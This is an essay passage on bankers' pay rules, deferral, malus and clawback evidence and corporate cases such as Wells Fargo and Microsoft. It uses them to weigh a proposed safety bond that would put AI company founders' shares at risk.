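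### Stock, debt and other people's money

Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) argue in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that bankers who receive stock can profit from bets that lose money overall. Bebchuk (2009) gave Congress the example of a bank with $100 of assets. Depositors supplied $90, bondholders $4, and a holding company the remaining $6 as equity. The holding company borrowed $2 of that $6, so its shareholders have only $4 at stake. The bank's manager is one of those shareholders because she is paid in holding company shares.

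Suppose an executive can place a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $14. The shareholders have only $4 invested and cannot lose more than that, so if the bet fails, other people bear the remaining $10 of the loss.

| Who | If the bet wins | If it loses | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$10 | −$4 | +$3 |
| Bondholders of both companies | 0 | −$6 | −$3 |
| Government, which guarantees the deposits | 0 | −$4 | −$2 |
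| Everyone together | +$10 | −$14 | −$2 |

The bet destroys $2 on average but earns the shareholders $3, so the manager has a reason to make it. Bebchuk and Spamann would tie her pay to the combined value of the shares and bonds. That value would rise or fall by $10, so on average she would neither gain nor lose from the bet. Her pay still wouldn't reflect the government's $4 loss, so Bebchuk suggested also linking pay to a market estimate of what a bailout might cost.

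In *Regulation of Executive Compensation in Financial Services*, the Squam Lake Working Group (2010), made up of fifteen academics, preferred holding back a fixed sum of money. A large bank might hold back 20% of each senior manager's annual pay for five years, and managers would lose the money if the bank went bankrupt or needed a bailout. A manager earning $10 million a year would eventually have $10 million at stake. She could lose all of it if a gamble failed, but it wouldn't grow if the gamble succeeded. Resigning wouldn't get her the money any sooner.

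The proposal closest to a safety bond came from William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry*, Dudley (2014) noted that the largest American banks had incurred well over $100 billion in fines since 2008, and that shareholders paid such fines. He wanted senior managers and other major risk-takers to pay a sizeable part of any large fine out of their own deferred pay, which would serve as a "performance bond". The bank would owe them this pay as debt. None of it would vest for perhaps five years, and it would then vest evenly over another five, because misconduct can take a decade to come to light. If a fine used up too much of the pool, the bank would defer more of their pay until the pool was rebuilt.

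Under this plan, a public authority sets the fine, so the bank's managers don't judge their own conduct. Dudley also expected people to watch their colleagues, since a fine for anyone's misconduct would come out of everyone's money. That may work in a small group whose members can stop a problem early. But after a serious violation, colleagues would have the same reason to hide it as employees who had pledged shares.

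The threat of losing a fixed sum in bankruptcy does little to deter risk-taking when a bank is already likely to fail. The economist Alex Edmans explained in City AM that a chief executive who is no worse off in a severe bankruptcy than in a mild one might as well gamble. *Inside Debt* (Edmans and Liu, 2011) models a remedy, which is to pay managers partly in their own company's debt. Suppose a company owes $100 million and its manager holds 1% of the debt. If it goes bankrupt with $80 million left, she gets $800,000, but if it has only $20 million left, she gets $200,000. Her shares are worthless in both cases, and so is a Squam Lake holdback, which she could collect only after the other creditors had been repaid in full. Edmans and Liu find that the best mix usually leans towards equity rather than equal proportions of debt and equity, because equity gives managers more reason to work hard.

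Defenders of stock pay thought the main problem was that bankers could sell their shares too soon. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied the 14 largest American financial institutions from 2000 to 2008 and concluded that executives' pay had led to excessive risk-taking. They still recommended that all incentive pay consist of restricted stock and options. Bhagat and Romano would bar executives from selling until at least two to four years after they leave, so that they couldn't sell at the peak and leave others with the losses. Bebchuk objects that such rules encourage the most successful executives to leave, since leaving is how they get their money. He would release a fifth of the shares in each of the five years after they vest. A longer wait also doesn't remove the incentive to take the bet in the table, which pays off even for shareholders who never sell.

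Researchers also disagree about whether incentives caused the crisis. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and that the executives lost heavily on their own stock. This suggests that the executives misjudged the risks rather than knowingly gambled with other people's money. Bhagat and Bolton's results mostly suggest the opposite.

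The case against stock applies only partly to a safety bond. Like bankers, an AI company's founders keep their share of the gains from a gamble and leave other people with most of a catastrophic loss. But a bank's creditors are among the main victims when it fails, while most victims of an AI disaster would never have lent the developer money. Paying the developer's executives in debt would therefore do little to make them care about the public. Bankers' stock also stops deterring them once losses have wiped out its value, but shares under a safety bond can be forfeited before that happens.

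The argument is stronger when a developer is close to failure, because its founders have little share value left to lose and a risky bet might save the company. Cash in escrow would still deter them, which is another reason for the minimum dollar value suggested earlier.

### Britain's rules for bankers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has pay rules for "material risk takers", meaning staff whose decisions could seriously affect a bank's risks. Banks must defer part of these employees' bonuses so that they can cancel it later, and must be able to claw back bonuses already paid. At least half of each bonus has to be in shares or similar instruments. Until 2025, some senior managers had to wait three years for the first deferred payment and seven for the last.

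The PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered and let deferred bonuses vest gradually from the start. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. On a £1 million bonus, a bank must defer £468,000, down from £600,000 under the old rules, and can release £117,000 of it a year. Clawback periods remain five years, or seven for senior managers, according to *Bankers bonuses*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

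The PRA wanted British banks to compete better for staff, but it also had evidence about how long bad decisions take to surface. In its analysis of recent years, 70% of adverse outcomes came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half did within three. If a banker is awarded a bonus soon after a bad decision and the deferred part vests in four equal annual instalments, then in more than half of cases she would receive at least three quarters of the deferred part before anyone noticed.

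The PRA partly addresses this by expecting banks to freeze a person's awards while they investigate her, and by letting them cut unvested bonuses from other years. But the true delays may be longer than those in its figures, which leave out failures that nobody has discovered yet.

AI developers' breaches may surface faster or slower than banks' mistakes, but nobody has comparable figures. If breaches took as long to surface, the two-year escrow described earlier for an engineer's shares would be too short. Three years after her breach, the escrow agent would hold only 6,000 of her 48,000 shares. A founder's bond can more easily be made to last longer, because she doesn't rely on the shares as wages.

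Under the 2025 reform, banks should also consider cutting the pay of managers above the people directly involved when something goes wrong. This supports taking pledges from executives as well as from the people who carried out the work. However, the PRA declined to define how serious a failure must be before a bank cuts pay. It left that decision to each bank, whereas under a safety bond an arbitrator would make it.

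### How often banks take the money

Banks prefer to reduce a bonus before they award it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, found that banks usually cut the current year's bonus and that banks in many countries still rarely cancelled deferred pay (FSB 2017). FSB (2021) found that cancellation had become common but clawback, the recovery of pay already received, had not. In November 2024 the FSB reported that clawback was still difficult to enforce and often led to long legal battles, especially in the United States and Europe. Some countries' labour laws prevent it altogether.

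In 2018 Barclays took £500,000 from the bonus of its chief executive, Jes Staley, after he tried to identify a whistleblower. The case is well known as an example of clawback, but Guerdon Associates' *An oft cited case of banker remuneration clawback in action probably isn’t* points out that the bank never said it had used its clawback power, and may instead have cancelled pay he had not yet received.

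The wording of triggers explains part of this reluctance. According to WTW's *Malus and clawback* (2024), British companies typically limited both powers to gross misconduct and misstated results. The Investment Association, which represents British fund managers, complained in 2018 that these triggers were hard to prove and that companies therefore rarely used them. A rarely used penalty may still deter people, but not if they know that nobody can prove the offence. Releasing a model before a test was finished would be easier to prove than gross misconduct, because it depends mostly on dates rather than on a judgement about someone's character and intentions.

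Putting pay at risk can also make it more expensive. *Does the bonus cap work?*, by Sakalauskaite and Harris, used pay data from six large British banks to study deferral and the cap that then limited bonuses to one or two times salary. The cap moved money from bonuses to salaries without reducing total pay. They also found some evidence that deferral increased total pay, presumably because bankers wanted compensation for the wait and the risk. A developer might likewise have to pay executives more to get them to post a bond. Paying them more in advance would not weaken the bond, provided they kept the extra money even if they later forfeited their shares.

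### Testing bonus rules in a laboratory

It is hard to tell from banks' records whether deferral makes anyone more careful, because the rules arrived alongside many other reforms. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, therefore ran an experiment with 173 people. Each person chose one of six assets for an imaginary bank, some safe and some risky. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to three kinds of bonus:

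- a bonus proportional to any profit
- the same bonus up to a maximum
- the same bonus, but only if the asset also avoided failing in the following period

The third version imitates malus by paying the bonus only if the asset succeeds in both periods, which makes risky assets less attractive. An asset with a 95% chance of success in each period pays a bonus about 90% of the time, while one with an 85% chance pays only about 72% of the time.

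Participants with a simple proportional bonus took more risk than they had with an imaginary inheritance of their own. Those with a cap or malus chose high-risk assets less often than the proportional group. But the cap may have reduced effort. In a separate task, participants could do arithmetic to reveal more assets, and 19.3% of the capped group didn't attempt any, compared with 8.8% of the proportional group and 6.8% of the malus group. These percentages represent only eleven, five and four people, in groups of fewer than 60, so they are weak evidence against caps. The malus group's result gives some reassurance that putting a bonus at risk need not discourage effort.

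The most worrying result for a safety bond came when the experimenters paid a bonus only to people who reached a profit target too high for safe assets to meet. All three groups took more risk, and the differences in risk-taking between them were no longer statistically significant. In a later experiment by Harris, Tanaka and Soane with 253 people, making bonuses depend on beating other participants also increased risk-taking and greatly weakened the effects of both the cap and malus.

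Frontier AI companies also compete for a prize that may go mainly to whoever arrives first. If founders respond as the participants did, a bond that would restrain them in a less competitive market could fail in a race. More encouragingly, participants in the later experiment took less risk when their bonus also required their team to avoid a loss. This lends a little support to joint bonds for several founders, or even several companies, though the laboratory teams could not hide their losses, as founders or companies might.

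*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019) acknowledges that people playing for small sums can't show how real bankers respond to real regulations. The average participant in the first experiment took home less than £20. The malus condition also depended on luck, whereas a founder can avoid losing her shares by keeping the rule. That should make a safety bond more effective than malus was in the experiment, at least when she can keep the rule without losing the race.

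### What managers did after companies adopted clawbacks

Many American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the SEC required listed companies to have them. Ilona Babenko and her co-authors compared companies with and without clawbacks, and found that adopters became less risky and made more cautious investment and financing decisions. The clawbacks may have caused this, but boards chose whether to adopt them, and a board that was becoming more cautious might have both adopted a clawback and reduced risk for other reasons. The result also isn't clearly good for safety, because a company can reduce its financial risk by cutting research that won't pay off for years, and some of that research might be on safety.

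Lilian Chan and her co-authors found that clawbacks changed how managers inflated profits but didn't reduce the total amount of manipulation. After companies adopted clawbacks, managers relied less on accounting choices, such as assuming that more customers would pay their bills, and more on cutting spending such as research. Clawbacks usually apply when a company has to correct its accounts, so they penalise the first method but not the second. Profits and share prices improved for a while, but the improvement reversed after about three years.

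A founder under a safety bond could make the same kind of switch, by keeping an untested model for internal use or by giving evaluators the required hours but less useful access. The company would comply fully with its policy without being any safer. The reviewer who approves changes to that policy should therefore also be able to propose new rules when the company moves a risk outside the existing ones, but founders would reasonably refuse to let new rules apply to earlier conduct.

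### Wells Fargo's late forfeitures

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for, because they could not otherwise meet the sales targets their managers had set. In a report published in April 2017, the bank's independent directors traced the problem back to at least 2002. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice between 2011 and 2016, before its senior executives lost anything.

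The executives' losses came in two rounds:

| Executive | September 2016 | April 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | $41 million of unvested stock | $28 million the bank had already paid him | $69 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the branch network | $19 million of unvested stock | $47.3 million of unused options | $66.3 million |

Including smaller cuts for other executives, the total came to more than $180 million. These are among the largest sums any company has taken from executives for misconduct, and they show that a board can impose such penalties. But about four fifths of what Stumpf and Tolstedt lost was stock or options the bank had not yet delivered as shares or cash. Only the $28 million was clawback in the strict sense. Stumpf still left with more than $100 million in shares and retirement benefits.

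The delay is harder to excuse, since the first forfeitures came some fourteen years after the misconduct began. *An Alternative to Clawbacks* notes that Wells Fargo had an unusually powerful clawback policy, but that its directors acted almost three years after learning of the problem, and only under intense shareholder pressure. Stumpf lost his stock in September 2016, after regulators had fined the bank $185 million that month and a week after a Senate committee had questioned him on live television.

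So the policy was in place during the misconduct and evidently didn't stop it. One likely reason is that executives saw little chance of their own board using it, so the policy may not have met the earlier condition for deterrence even though the sum at stake was large. An arbitrator with a deadline would remove the years of delay after the board learned of the misconduct, but not the decade or so before that.

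### Microsoft's security bonuses

Safety bonuses can fail even when a company follows its own rules for paying them. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The following spring, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety and paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. Its measure gave a lot of weight to how often workers got hurt. Because minor injuries are far more common than explosions, a year with few of them could score well despite a disaster. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. An AI developer that rewarded its executives for a low number of safety incidents could likewise end up paying them bonuses after a catastrophe.

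In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress in security. The year before, Chinese hackers had broken into the email accounts of senior American officials through its systems, and a government review blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that from July a third of the individual-performance part of each executive's annual bonus would depend solely on security.

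The rest of the bonus depends mostly on financial results, so security accounts for much less than a third of the whole bonus. If individual performance made up half of the bonus, for example, security would account for a sixth. The rule doesn't cover stock awards, which are a far larger part of top executives' pay. The Microsoft board's compensation committee judges how well each executive has done.

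The only known reduction came before the new formula applied. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the committee to cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, most of it in stock. The cut cost him about 6% of what he would otherwise have received. He publicly accepted responsibility by asking for it, but a voluntary loss of that size is hardly a deterrent.

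No company that specialises in frontier AI appears to have published a comparable rule putting a stated share of executives' pay at risk over the safety of its models. Such a rule would be much easier to adopt than a founders' bond, because a board can change next year's bonuses without asking anyone to deposit shares. But annual bonuses would matter little to founders who already own billions of dollars of stock.
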